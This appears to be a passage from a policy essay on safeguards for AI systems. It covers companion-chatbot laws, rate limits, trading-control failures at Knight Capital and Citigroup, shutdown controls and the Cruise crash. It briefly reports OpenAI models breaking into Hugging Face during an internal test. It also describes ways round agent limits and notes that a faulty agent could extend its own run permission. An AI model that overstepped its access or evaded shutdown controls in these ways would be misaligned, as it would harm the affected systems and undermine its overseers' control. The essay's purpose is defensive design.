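| Enforcement | Lawsuits by injured users, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Warnings, fines and orders to suspend the service |

China's largest fine under these rules is 200,000 yuan, which Latham & Watkins put at about $30,000. That would hardly trouble a large company, but the power to stop new registrations or close the service is a much greater threat. App stores must also check that companion apps have completed their safety assessments before listing them.

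### What happened after the rules took effect

No published study appears to have measured whether either law's reminders reduce the time people spend with chatbots. The clearest early effect in China was that companies withdrew products. Sixth Tone reported that ByteDance and Alibaba discontinued the companion features of their main chatbots on the day the rules took effect. Alibaba closed its service immediately, while ByteDance gave users three months to move their data to its sister app, Maoxiang. Some users may therefore have continued using companion chatbots there.

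The withdrawals also harmed users in a way that a reminder would not. CNA's *'Like my lover'* described users archiving their chats and grieving in public for companions they had talked to for years. A rule that leads a company to close a service removes its benefits along with its harms, and the users most attached to it lose the most.

Evidence on services that remained open comes mostly from interviews. Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* quotes a 20-year-old student who now sees pop-ups showing how long she has chatted each day. It also quotes a girl in ninth grade who could still use an app's adult mode, which had no time limit, and send more than 1,000 messages in one session. Global Times is a state newspaper, and a few interviews can't show how common either experience is. But the girl's account does identify a gap, because the app let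 users choose their own mode and a minor could choose the adult one.

California's duty to refer suicidal users is easier to test, because an evaluator can pose as a user and check for a referral. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared companion apps with general-purpose language models. When the simulated user expressed suicidal thoughts, the companion apps gave a crisis referral in 5.4% of cases and the general models in 82.9%. The general models' rate rose to 96.7% when the user was planning suicide. The companion apps listened without judgement about 60% as often as the general models, so a chatbot can sound supportive and still omit the referral. The study was not an audit under SB 243, but a referral rate near 5% suggests that some products fall far short of California's requirement.

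The reports SB 243 requires may not reveal such a gap. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they issued in the previous year, and the office will publish the data. Operators don't have to report how many users needed a referral. If one app gave a referral in 5.4% of 100,000 conversations in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts, and another did so in 82.9% of 5,000, the first would report 5,400 referrals and the second 4,145. The far worse service would therefore report more referrals.

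*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) says it is unclear how effective California's safeguards will be, or how effective they must be to comply. A required miss rate, tested with simulated users, would define how effective they must be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) analyses a further bill on children's safety, SB 1119, which had passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0.

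### What China's gaming limits suggest

The best evidence on compulsory time limits comes from video games. In November 2019 China restricted players under 18 to 1.5 hours of online gaming a day, or 3 hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. The rule required game companies to stop the player, not just issue a reminder.

In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) examined about 7 billion hours of play on 2.4 billion gamer profiles in mainland China. The data came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track their use. They compared the 11 weeks before the rule with the 11 weeks after, and defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week.

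Heavy play rose slightly after the rule, from 0.77% of profiles in an average week to 0.88%. The odds of heavy play rose by a factor of 1.14, well below the doubling that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest change that would matter in practice. Belgium, Poland, Russia and several other countries saw larger increases over the same weeks, so the rise is not evidence that the rule backfired.

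Average play also rose, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. After allowing for each player's habits and a general decline over time, the researchers found that individuals in a sample of 10,000 regular players became somewhat more likely to play heavily. In September 2021 China tightened the rule to one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, and heavy play rose again, from 0.44% to 0.59%.

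These results are weaker evidence about minors than the size of the dataset suggests, because the data did not include players' ages. The games company Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playtime on its Chinese games in September 2020. If they accounted for the same share of heavy play in the Unity data, a rule that ended all heavy play by minors would have lowered the overall rate only from 0.77% to about 0.72%. The rate varied by much more than that from week to week. Minors' share may have been higher before the rule, but they would have had to make up about half of all heavy players for the rule to halve the total, even if it stopped every minor from playing heavily.

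Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that the missing ages are a key limitation, but still think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation. The study rules out a large fall in heavy gaming across this part of the market, but can't show whether minors played less. It also mainly covers smaller developers, and some young players may have moved to their games from those of large companies that enforced the rule.

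The ways around the gaming limit are probably a better guide for chatbots than the overall result. Minors could use an adult's account, use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be abroad, or choose a game whose maker ignored the rule. The researchers could not tell how much each contributed. They found no rise in new accounts, which is consistent with minors either borrowing existing accounts or obeying the rule. A teenager who wants to keep talking to a chatbot could use all three routes.

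From 2011 to 2021, South Korea banned under-16s from playing online games between midnight and early morning. Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis that found no reduction in playtime there either, but it relied on players' self-reports.

### How limits fail and what can be done

Spreading use over fifty accounts would raise the half-hour maximum in the earlier example from 350 actions to 17,500. An operator can reduce this problem by giving each verified person a single allowance and by setting a low starting limit for new accounts. It can also cap a tool's total use across all customers, but then one attacker can use up the allowance and lock everyone else out. Reserving part of that allowance for established customers reduces the risk. Verifying identities reduces privacy, which is especially serious for a service where people discuss their mental health.

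Someone patient can do harm without reaching the limit. An agent that copies five customer records a minute stays below a cap of 10 a minute, yet it takes 50,400 records in a week. A second bucket can limit this by covering a longer period, with each action using a token from both. If the second bucket holds 500 tokens and gains 500 a day, the agent can copy at most 4,000 records in the week. The long-term cap has to allow for the busiest legitimate users, so some slow leaks will still stay under it, and someone has to examine the logs to find them.

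A limit on the number of actions does not help when a single action can cause serious harm, such as deleting a database or paying a fraudster €1 million. A cap on the amount can block the payment. An operator can require approval for deletions, but the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Delay is often better because it gives people time to notice a mistake. The system might hold large payments for an hour and keep deleted data recoverable for 30 days. Neither measure works for dangerous information, which a user can copy as soon as it appears, so that risk has to be handled by filters and the model's training.

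Limits can also delay urgent work. Suppose a town uses an agent to send 500 flood warnings. With *B* = 50 and *r* = 10, the last warning leaves 45 minutes after the first. Raising *B* to 200 and lowering *r* to 5 would let 200 warnings go out at once while keeping the half-hour bound at 350 actions. However, a fault detected after 5 minutes could already have caused 225 actions, compared with 100 under the old settings. The town could instead arrange a higher emergency limit that a named official switches on and that expires automatically. The operator would have to recalculate the bound for the time it is on.

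Reminders have the most obvious weakness, since a user can dismiss one and carry on. They slow the user for only a moment, so they hardly count as a safeguard layer. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, argues that a single notice that the user is talking to AI is not enough when the business model encourages long, frequent and intimate conversations. Providers could repeat the notice, but people may pay less attention each time, as Anthropic's testers did with permission prompts.

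China's two-hour reminder counts only continuous use, so someone who chats for an hour and 50 minutes five times a day, with proper breaks in between, can spend over nine hours with the chatbot without triggering it. Counting total daily time would close this gap. A compulsory pause would be harder to ignore than a reminder, but it could cut off someone in distress, so the service would need to provide the crisis referral first and keep help available during the pause.

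Making it easy to leave is a simpler measure. China's Article 19 requires a companion service to stop promptly when the user asks to exit, and forbids the provider from prolonging the conversation. Providers could also test their reminders by showing different versions to randomly chosen groups and recording how many people stop within ten minutes. China's safety assessments must cover how long people use a service, but neither China nor California requires providers to publish whether a reminder led anyone to stop.

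## The record of compulsory controls in automated trading

Share trading provides better evidence than chatbots do about what happens when people can dismiss a warning. Trading programs send orders much faster than anyone can read them, so regulators in the United States and Europe require brokers to put controls that do not use machine learning between the programs and the exchanges. The regulators have also published detailed accounts of two expensive failures. In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading. In 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion.

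### How far the comparison goes

Trading controls are safeguard layers, like the permission rules and rate limits around AI agents. Both guard against a program repeating a small mistake thousands of times before anyone understands what is happening.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. An order to buy shares has only a few fields, so a simple check can multiply the quantity by the price to find how much the order could cost. No similar calculation works for an agent's command to change a database. Orders also go through a few gateways to known exchanges, while an agent may act through a browser, an email account and its own code. Trading losses are measured in dollars and usually appear within minutes, so a broker soon learns if it has set a limit too high.

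Knight's errors moved the prices that other investors paid, but Knight bore the $460 million loss itself. Brokers therefore have a stronger motive to install good controls than an AI company whose failures mainly harm outsiders. Neither failure involved an attacker. The record is most useful for judging limits on agents that might pay, buy or send things by mistake, and much less useful for judging safeguards on chatbots that people try to trick into giving dangerous information.

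### What the rules require

The American rule is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted it in November 2010, and most of it took effect in July 2011. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

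The rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires two kinds of financial control. One rejects orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a preset credit or capital limit. The other rejects orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so customers can't loosen them.

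The EU's equivalent, a technical standard called RTS 6 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017), specifies the controls in more detail. The UK kept it after leaving the EU.

| Control | US Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Single orders | Reject orders outside "appropriate" price or size limits | Price limits, maximum value and maximum volume |
| Total exposure | Credit or capital limits for each customer and for the broker | Market and credit risk limits, applied where appropriate to clients, traders, desks or the whole firm |
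| Speed | Price and size checks over a short period | Cap on messages to exchanges, and a shut-off after a set number of repeated executions |
| Emergency stop | Not specified | Immediate cancellation of any or all unexecuted orders |
| Monitoring | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds |
| Testing | Not specified | Separate test environment, and yearly stress tests at twice the highest volume of the previous six months |
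| Review | Yearly, with certification by the chief executive | Yearly self-assessment, with internal audit and senior management's approval |

RTS 6 requires a trading system to shut off once a strategy has run a number of times set by the firm. The system stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. This is stricter than a token bucket, which would let a program stuck in a loop continue at a slower pace.

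RTS 6 also allows a firm to override a control that has blocked an order, but only temporarily, for that specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management department must verify the override and a designated person must authorise it.

Neither rule sets a numerical limit on orders, which makes sense because a trade that is routine for a large bank could bankrupt a small broker. But it means a firm can install every required control and still set the limits too high to be effective.

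Another European standard, RTS 7 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, 2017), sets separate duties for exchanges. The copy published by Better Regulation, a legal information service, lists a cap on the orders each member may send per second, mechanisms to manage volatility, and a kill function that can cancel a member's orders. An exchange doesn't normally share a broker's software or staff, so its checks are more likely to be independent than a second check inside the broker.

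These duties apply whatever kind of program generates an order, so a broker that connected a language model to an exchange would need the same controls. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025) that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority their users intended to give them. It suggested restricting what agents can do. The report is guidance and creates no new legal duty.

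### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the failure to old code.

Knight's order router split customers' large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

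In late July 2012 Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it could no longer tell when a parent order was complete.

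The faulty code turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares it had sold without owning.

Several controls were in place, but none of them stopped the orders.

| Control | What it checked | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
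| Checks before the router | Orders on their way to the router | The router created the faulty orders afterwards |
| Price cap | Whether a price was within 9.5% of the best market price | It didn't cover orders received before the market opened, such as the 212 |
| $2 million account limit | Holdings in the account where the unexplained trades collected | Nothing connected it to the router |
| Risk monitor | Holdings after each trade | It relied on people watching, raised no alarms, didn't show the limits and lagged at busy times |

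The child orders were faulty because there were far too many of them, a problem that a check on each order's price or size could easily miss. Knight could have caught the error by comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, or by automatically limiting the total position. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the account's $2 million limit within a second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. With that limit, Knight would have lost about $7 million if losses grew in proportion to the positions.

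Knight took so long to stop the router because employees tried to find the fault while it was still connected to the market. An internal system had sent 97 emails before the market opened, identifying the error as "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. In one attempted repair, employees removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

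The failure came a year after the market access rule took effect, but Knight lacked some of the most important controls the rule requires, so the failure is weak evidence against those controls. It is stronger evidence against relying on a company to review itself. Knight's initial review listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight's chief executive then signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, confirmed only that the company had "processes" to comply.

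Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data. It fixed only that particular problem. One of its trading groups already had a control that automatically shut down some strategies when they passed a profit-and-loss limit, so the firm knew how to build one. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule and less than 3% of what the later error had cost Knight.

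### Citigroup, May 2022

Citigroup's mistaken order went through more layers of controls than Knight's, and the regulators published how much of it most of those layers stopped. The figures are in the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in British financial markets. The *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms, also describes several earlier failures.

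On the morning of 2 May, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's order. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box next to it for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software created a basket of 349 orders with a total value of $444 billion.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
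|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | | $1.4 billion |

The values are rounded, and the $1.4 billion includes shares sold from orders that were later suspended. By value, 99.7% of the mistaken basket never sold, but the 0.3% that did was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. When an error is large enough, the percentage a safeguard blocks can therefore be a poor guide to the damage.

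The hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override, checked each order separately and cancelled any above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most got through. Since 2013, Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had also used a hard block on the total value of a basket, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The London basket was 111 times that size, so the same block would have cancelled all of it.

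Much of the protection came from the trading algorithm, which spread each sale over the rest of the day to get a good price. It followed an estimate of how many shares normally changed hands at each time, and sold about $100 million a minute for nearly 14 minutes. The whole basket could otherwise have reached the exchanges much faster. Limits on the rate of messages also seem to have been important, as they accounted for 234 suspension alerts. A separate check on price movements suspended only eight orders. Citigroup had loosened that check from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since.

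### Why the trader overrode the warnings

The order software displayed 711 messages in one window, with only 18 visible at a time. It mixed 65 messages about hard blocks with 646 warnings the trader could dismiss. One button overrode all the warnings, and the trader clicked it without scrolling down. After an error in November 2020, a trader on the same desk had told Citigroup that this window appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Traders therefore had some reason to assume it was unimportant.

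Missing market data also made this mistake harder to notice. One field on the screen normally showed the value of the basket, but without an index price the system multiplied the number of units by −1. The trader saw −58,000,000, which matched the intended $58 million apart from the minus sign. The warning about the basket's total value also needed market data, so it showed only that the value was unavailable, and it appeared at the bottom of the list. This was a common-cause failure, because the same missing data weakened both checks.

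Other fields did show the correct total, and the trader clicked "OK" in a final confirmation window that showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

Two monitoring teams could have caught the error. The first team's usual staff were on leave, and their replacements, who normally watched orders from outside clients, didn't pass on 284 alerts about large orders. The second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The trader noticed the mistake at 09:07 while checking another screen and cancelled the orders at 09:10:30 after several attempts. The second team emailed the replacements 20 minutes after the cancellation and followed up four hours later.

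Citigroup's internal auditors had warned in August 2020 that nobody was checking whether traders had good reasons for overriding warnings. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. Within 11 days of the incident, Citigroup had added the $4 billion basket limit in London, cut the limit on a single order to $250 million and returned the price check to 5%.

### When an exchange stops everyone

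A broker's controls check its own orders. Exchanges also use circuit breakers, which stop everyone's trading after a large price movement, and price bands, which prevent trades too far from a recent price. Both use written thresholds based on price, so they work the same way whether a faulty program or bad news caused a fall.

In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Trading stopped at the 7% threshold four times in March 2020.

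| Date | Time of halt | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index closed below the 7% trigger on three of the four days, but nobody knows how far it would have fallen without the halts. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Some of its members run the halts, so they weren't neutral, and the evidence came from only four halts in ten days.

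Critics argue that selling can speed up as prices near the limit that triggers a halt, because investors who fear being unable to sell during the halt try to sell before it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues showed in a mathematical model that a circuit breaker could lower prices, increase volatility and make its own threshold more likely to be reached.

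Evidence from real markets is less consistent. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, studied Taiwanese shares, whose prices could move by at most 7% a day. Prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but evidence of the same effect near the lower limit was weak. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, found that traders changed their behaviour in anticipation of pauses in individual American shares. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders settle on a new price, but they increased volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices afterwards. The March 2020 halts are a poor test of the magnet effect because three of them came within six minutes of the market opening, which left little time for a rush to trade beforehand.

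Closely spaced thresholds seem particularly risky. On 27 October 1997, American exchanges halted trading after the Dow Jones share index fell 350 points, or about 4.5%. Less than half an hour after they reopened, the index reached the next threshold, a 550-point fall, and trading ended for the day. China introduced halts at 5% and 7% in January 2016. The market hit both on the first trading day and again three days later, when it reached the second within a few minutes of reopening. The authorities then suspended the system. In both countries, less than three percentage points separated the thresholds, compared with six in the United States in 2020. With so few cases, the spacing may not explain the different outcomes.

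A very short pause can be enough when programs are driving a fall in prices. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which US regulators' staff investigated, one investor's program sold futures, contracts tied to the future value of a share index. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Other programs began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. An automatic five-second pause stopped the fall, and prices then recovered. The 9% limit did little to contain the harm because the amount it allowed grew with trading volume. A cap on an AI agent's activity should therefore be a fixed number, because a cap set as a share of recent activity could rise when a fault increases that activity.

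### Which designs worked

Citigroup's hard blocks cancelled every order they caught, but the warnings that the trader could dismiss did not stop any orders. This evidence comes from one person on one morning, but it is consistent with the results of Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. An operator should use a hard block for any action it would never legitimately want an agent to take, and should not treat a dismissible warning as equivalent protection.

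A hard block must allow the largest legitimate action, so it catches only very large errors. Citigroup's new basket limit is 69 times the size of the trade it meant to place that morning. A tenfold error would have produced a $580 million basket, well below the limit, and might have triggered only warnings. For large actions below the limit, an operator could follow RTS 6 and require approval from someone other than the requester. The approver should see a single total, and if the software can't calculate it, the action should not go ahead.

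Limits on total exposure would have stopped both the Citigroup and Knight failures early. Limits on single orders let most of Citigroup's basket through and were poorly suited to Knight's many small orders. Similarly, an AI agent with a €200 limit on each payment could make 10,000 payments of €150. A limit on the agent's total exposure should also count actions that it has started but not finished. Knight's position limits ignored outstanding orders, but RTS 6 requires firms to count an order towards their limits as soon as they send it.

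The last check should come immediately before an action leaves the operator's systems. Knight's checks ran before its router, so they couldn't catch errors the router introduced. Citigroup made a related mistake in January 2021 by switching off a check in its final system because an earlier system already ran it. A software bug also disabled three other controls, including the one that detected duplicate orders. That May, the system sent more than a million orders for one stock at about 600 a second. Citigroup's monitoring staff got no alarm because it depended on a disabled control. The exchange noticed the problem at 14:27, and Citigroup had stopped the orders by 14:45. At 600 a second, about 650,000 orders would have gone out between those times.

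These cases are better for comparing designs than for estimating how often trading controls fail, because regulators publish notices about serious failures, while mistaken orders that a hard block stops usually remain private.

When an operator loosens a limit during an emergency, it should set a date for the old value to return unless someone justifies an extension. Citigroup's price check stayed at its pandemic setting for more than two years, and the FCA found that the original 5% setting would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

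## Shutdown controls and the state they leave behind

A shutdown control, which the press calls a kill switch, is the technical means and the procedure for stopping an AI system. Citigroup's trader ended the mistaken sales by cancelling the remaining orders, which then had no further effect. An AI system can leave much more behind when it stops, because its agents may be halfway through changing a database or driving a car, and their passwords may still work. A law that requires a shutdown control therefore needs to cover what has to stop, how quickly, and what condition the system should be in afterwards.

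### What exactly stops

"Shut it down" can mean at least six things to a company that trains and runs AI models. One is to end all inference, the use of a trained model to produce answers or actions.

| What stops | Example | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| A session | End one agent's current job | The same customer's other jobs |
| An account | Suspend one customer | Any other accounts that customer has opened |
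| A capability | Turn off web browsing for everyone | The model's other uses |
| A model version | Withdraw the newest version | Older versions, which may share the fault |
| All inference | Stop every model from answering | Programs that agents have already started |
| A training run | Halt work on a new model | Models already in service |

An operator should generally choose the narrowest stop that contains the harm, since a wider one interrupts more uninvolved people. If one customer's agent is sending fraudulent invoices, suspending the account may be enough. If the fault is in the model version, other customers' agents will make the same mistake. An operator that doesn't yet know the cause may have to start with a wide stop and restore services as it rules causes out.

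Cutting off customers' access to a model can leave the company's own use running. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test, so suspending every customer would not have stopped them. Training runs are fairly easy to stop and restart, because developers regularly save copies of the weights and can resume from the latest. If they save a copy every three hours, an emergency stop loses at most three hours of work and adds the cost of idle computers.

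### Stopping a hosted model step by step

Suppose a provider runs a model on its own servers, and agents based on it pay bills and manage computers for 1,000 customers. Each agent repeatedly asks the model what to do, carries out the action and sends back the result.

The provider first closes the gateway, the server through which requests reach the model, so that agents cannot get new instructions. The provider also has to clear the queue of waiting requests and disable scheduled jobs, or some agents will start again as soon as the gateway reopens.

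Closing the gateway does not end actions that are already running. An agent may have started a program that copies files for hours without calling the model again. The provider therefore has to find and end these jobs, some of which may be on customers' machines. Operating systems usually let an administrator tell a program to exit and force it to close if it doesn't. A well-designed database undoes an incomplete group of changes when the program making them stops. Emails and payments that have already gone out are not undone automatically, so somebody has to check them individually.

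Next, the provider revokes the agents' credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give them access to other systems. Revocation may not take effect immediately, because some services accept a signed digital pass until it expires without checking whether the issuer has cancelled it. If passes last an hour, an agent's program could keep using one for up to an hour after the provider revokes it. Passes that last five minutes reduce the delay but need renewing twelve times as often.

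Cutting network access stops the agents' programs from reaching other systems even if their credentials still work. The provider should leave open a separate connection for its own staff, who otherwise can't see what is happening on the servers. If agents are attacking another company, the provider should cut the network first. But an agent partway through a legitimate transfer then can't finish or undo it.

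The provider then preserves the weights, the logs and the agents' working files, so that investigators can reproduce the fault. Cloud servers often erase temporary files when they shut down, so the provider has to copy logs continuously to storage that the agents can't alter. It also has to tell the customers and service operators who depend on the model what has stopped and what they should check.

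Finally, someone confirms the stop using evidence from outside the system that carried it out. A dashboard marked "off" may show only that the command was sent. Better evidence would be test requests that fail in every region, no unexpected network traffic, and no new actions in customers' own records.

### Controls that need a trigger and controls that need renewal

A triggered control stops the system when somebody sends a command, so the system keeps running if nobody notices the fault or the command doesn't arrive. A renewable control gives the system permission to run for a fixed period and stops it when that permission expires, unless the operator renews it. Train drivers have long used a similar device, the dead man's handle, which brakes the train if the driver lets go.

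Renewal limits how long an agent can run after its operator loses contact with it. With the earlier token bucket, which holds 50 actions and gains 10 a minute, an agent that loses contact can take at most 50 + 10 × 10 = 150 more actions after its last renewal if permission lasts 10 minutes. If permission lasts an hour, it can take at most 650. The mechanism that enforces the expiry has to be outside the agent, or a faulty agent could extend its own permission.

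The two designs fail differently.

| | Triggered control | Renewable control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator loses contact | System keeps running | System stops when permission expires |
| Nobody notices a fault | System keeps running | System keeps running if renewal is automatic |
| Control service breaks down | Nobody can stop the system | Everything stops, whether faulty or not |

An agent that tries repeatedly to renew its permission can avoid stopping needlessly because of one lost message. With a 10-minute permission and an attempt every two minutes, at least four attempts in a row would have to fail before the agent stopped. A renewal service outage of more than 10 minutes would still stop it. A longer permission tolerates longer outages but gives a runaway agent more time to act.

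Automatic renewal protects only against lost contact. Renewal can catch other faults only if it depends on a check, such as a person's approval or a passed safety test. People may approve renewals as carelessly as they approve permission prompts, so an operator shouldn't ask for approval too often.

A renewable control makes most sense where stopping does little damage, as with an agent that sorts old invoices. It is a poor choice for an agent that sends flood warnings, since a flood might cut the connection the agent needs for renewal. An operator can combine the two designs by giving agents short-lived credentials for dangerous actions and using a triggered control for the whole service.

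### How long a stop takes

The time to stop has three parts:

time to stop = detection + decision + execution

Detection ends when a person or an automatic alarm recognizes the problem, decision ends when a person with authority orders the stop, and execution ends when the harmful activity has ceased. Citigroup's mistaken sales had been running for about 10 minutes when the trader noticed them, and cancelling them took another three and a half minutes.

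Suppose an operator needs 20 minutes to detect a fault, 8 to decide to stop the agent and 2 to execute the stop. With the same token bucket, the agent can take 350 actions in those 30 minutes. Halving the execution time prevents only 10 of them. Letting the engineer on duty order the stop without a meeting might cut the decision to one minute, which prevents 70. An alarm that halves the detection time prevents 100. An instant "kill switch" helps little if people take half an hour to use it, as happened at Knight, where staff tried to repair a router while it was still trading.

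Automatic alarms help staff detect a problem sooner. Written thresholds help them decide faster whether to shut the system down, because they can agree in advance which events justify a stop. Software that runs the whole shutdown sequence shortens execution. A legal deadline for complying with a shutdown order covers only the time after the order arrives, so a law would need separate duties for detection and decision.

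Many companies probably don't know how long it would take them to shut down an AI system. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% of whom lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks is a software company that sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such a gap.

### Article 14 and the safe state

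From December 2027, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop function. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply each system so that the people overseeing it can intervene in its operation or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no maximum time for the system to halt.

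The stop function is for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A hospital could use it to stop its own diagnostic system, but Article 14 doesn't give it a way to stop the same system elsewhere. If the system relies on a model hosted by another company, that model would probably keep running for its other users.

The article doesn't define "safe state". In engineering, the term means the condition in which a system does the least harm after its safeguard has acted. For a factory press, that usually means the motor is switched off, but many AI systems have no safe state that simple.

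| System | What an abrupt stop could do | A safer state |
|---|---|---|
| Screening job applications | Leave applications unread past a deadline | Staff read them, and the employer extends the deadline |
| Paying invoices | Leave payments sent but not recorded | Complete the record of each payment and start no more |
| Controlling an insulin pump | Leave the patient without insulin | A limited dose that a doctor set in advance, with an alarm |
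| Driving a car | Block a junction or an ambulance | Depends on what is around and under the car |

In non-binding guidance on Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whatever the system's degree of autonomy, and a business continuity plan to restore the work the system supported. In its insulin example, the AI proposes each dose and a doctor approves or changes it. Switching off the AI leaves the doctor to set the dose, which is much safer than switching off a pump the AI controls directly.

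Shutting down an AI system immediately can leave things in an unsafe state. For example, an agent may need 30 seconds to undo a half-finished change, and stopping it sooner could leave customers' records unusable. But an agent that is deliberately deleting records should be stopped at once. A provider can handle both cases by offering a normal stop that lets work finish and an emergency stop that doesn't, with instructions on when to use each. The provider should also specify the conditions for restarting the system.

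### The Cruise collision

Driverless cars most clearly show what can go wrong when software chooses its own safe state. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

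Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Software wrongly classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | Taxi stops |
| 1.83 | Taxi starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and find it already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip causes the taxi to begin a gradual stop |
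| 8.8 | Taxi comes to rest |

The taxi stood still for only a twentieth of a second. Its software could have continued the manoeuvre for up to 100 feet, but the car stopped because the pedestrian's body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's own movement. The software never recognized that somebody was underneath.

The pull-over was a safety feature meant to bring the car to what carmakers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software determined whether the car pulled over or stayed put based on the type of collision, including the location and apparent severity of the impact. The car pulled over when it should have stayed put because the software had misclassified the collision.

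This was partly because the pedestrian was too close to the car for its laser sensors to detect her properly. The same blind spot contributed to the car misreading the crash and failing to notice her afterwards, which makes it a common-cause failure. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't identify them as part of a person. A control that chooses a safe state therefore needs information that doesn't depend entirely on whatever has just failed. If it has none, it should wait for help before doing anything that can't be undone.

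Waiting would probably have helped here, since remote staff connected within five seconds. Koopman recommends that after a collision the car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. The technical report commissioned by Cruise acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have stopped to look.

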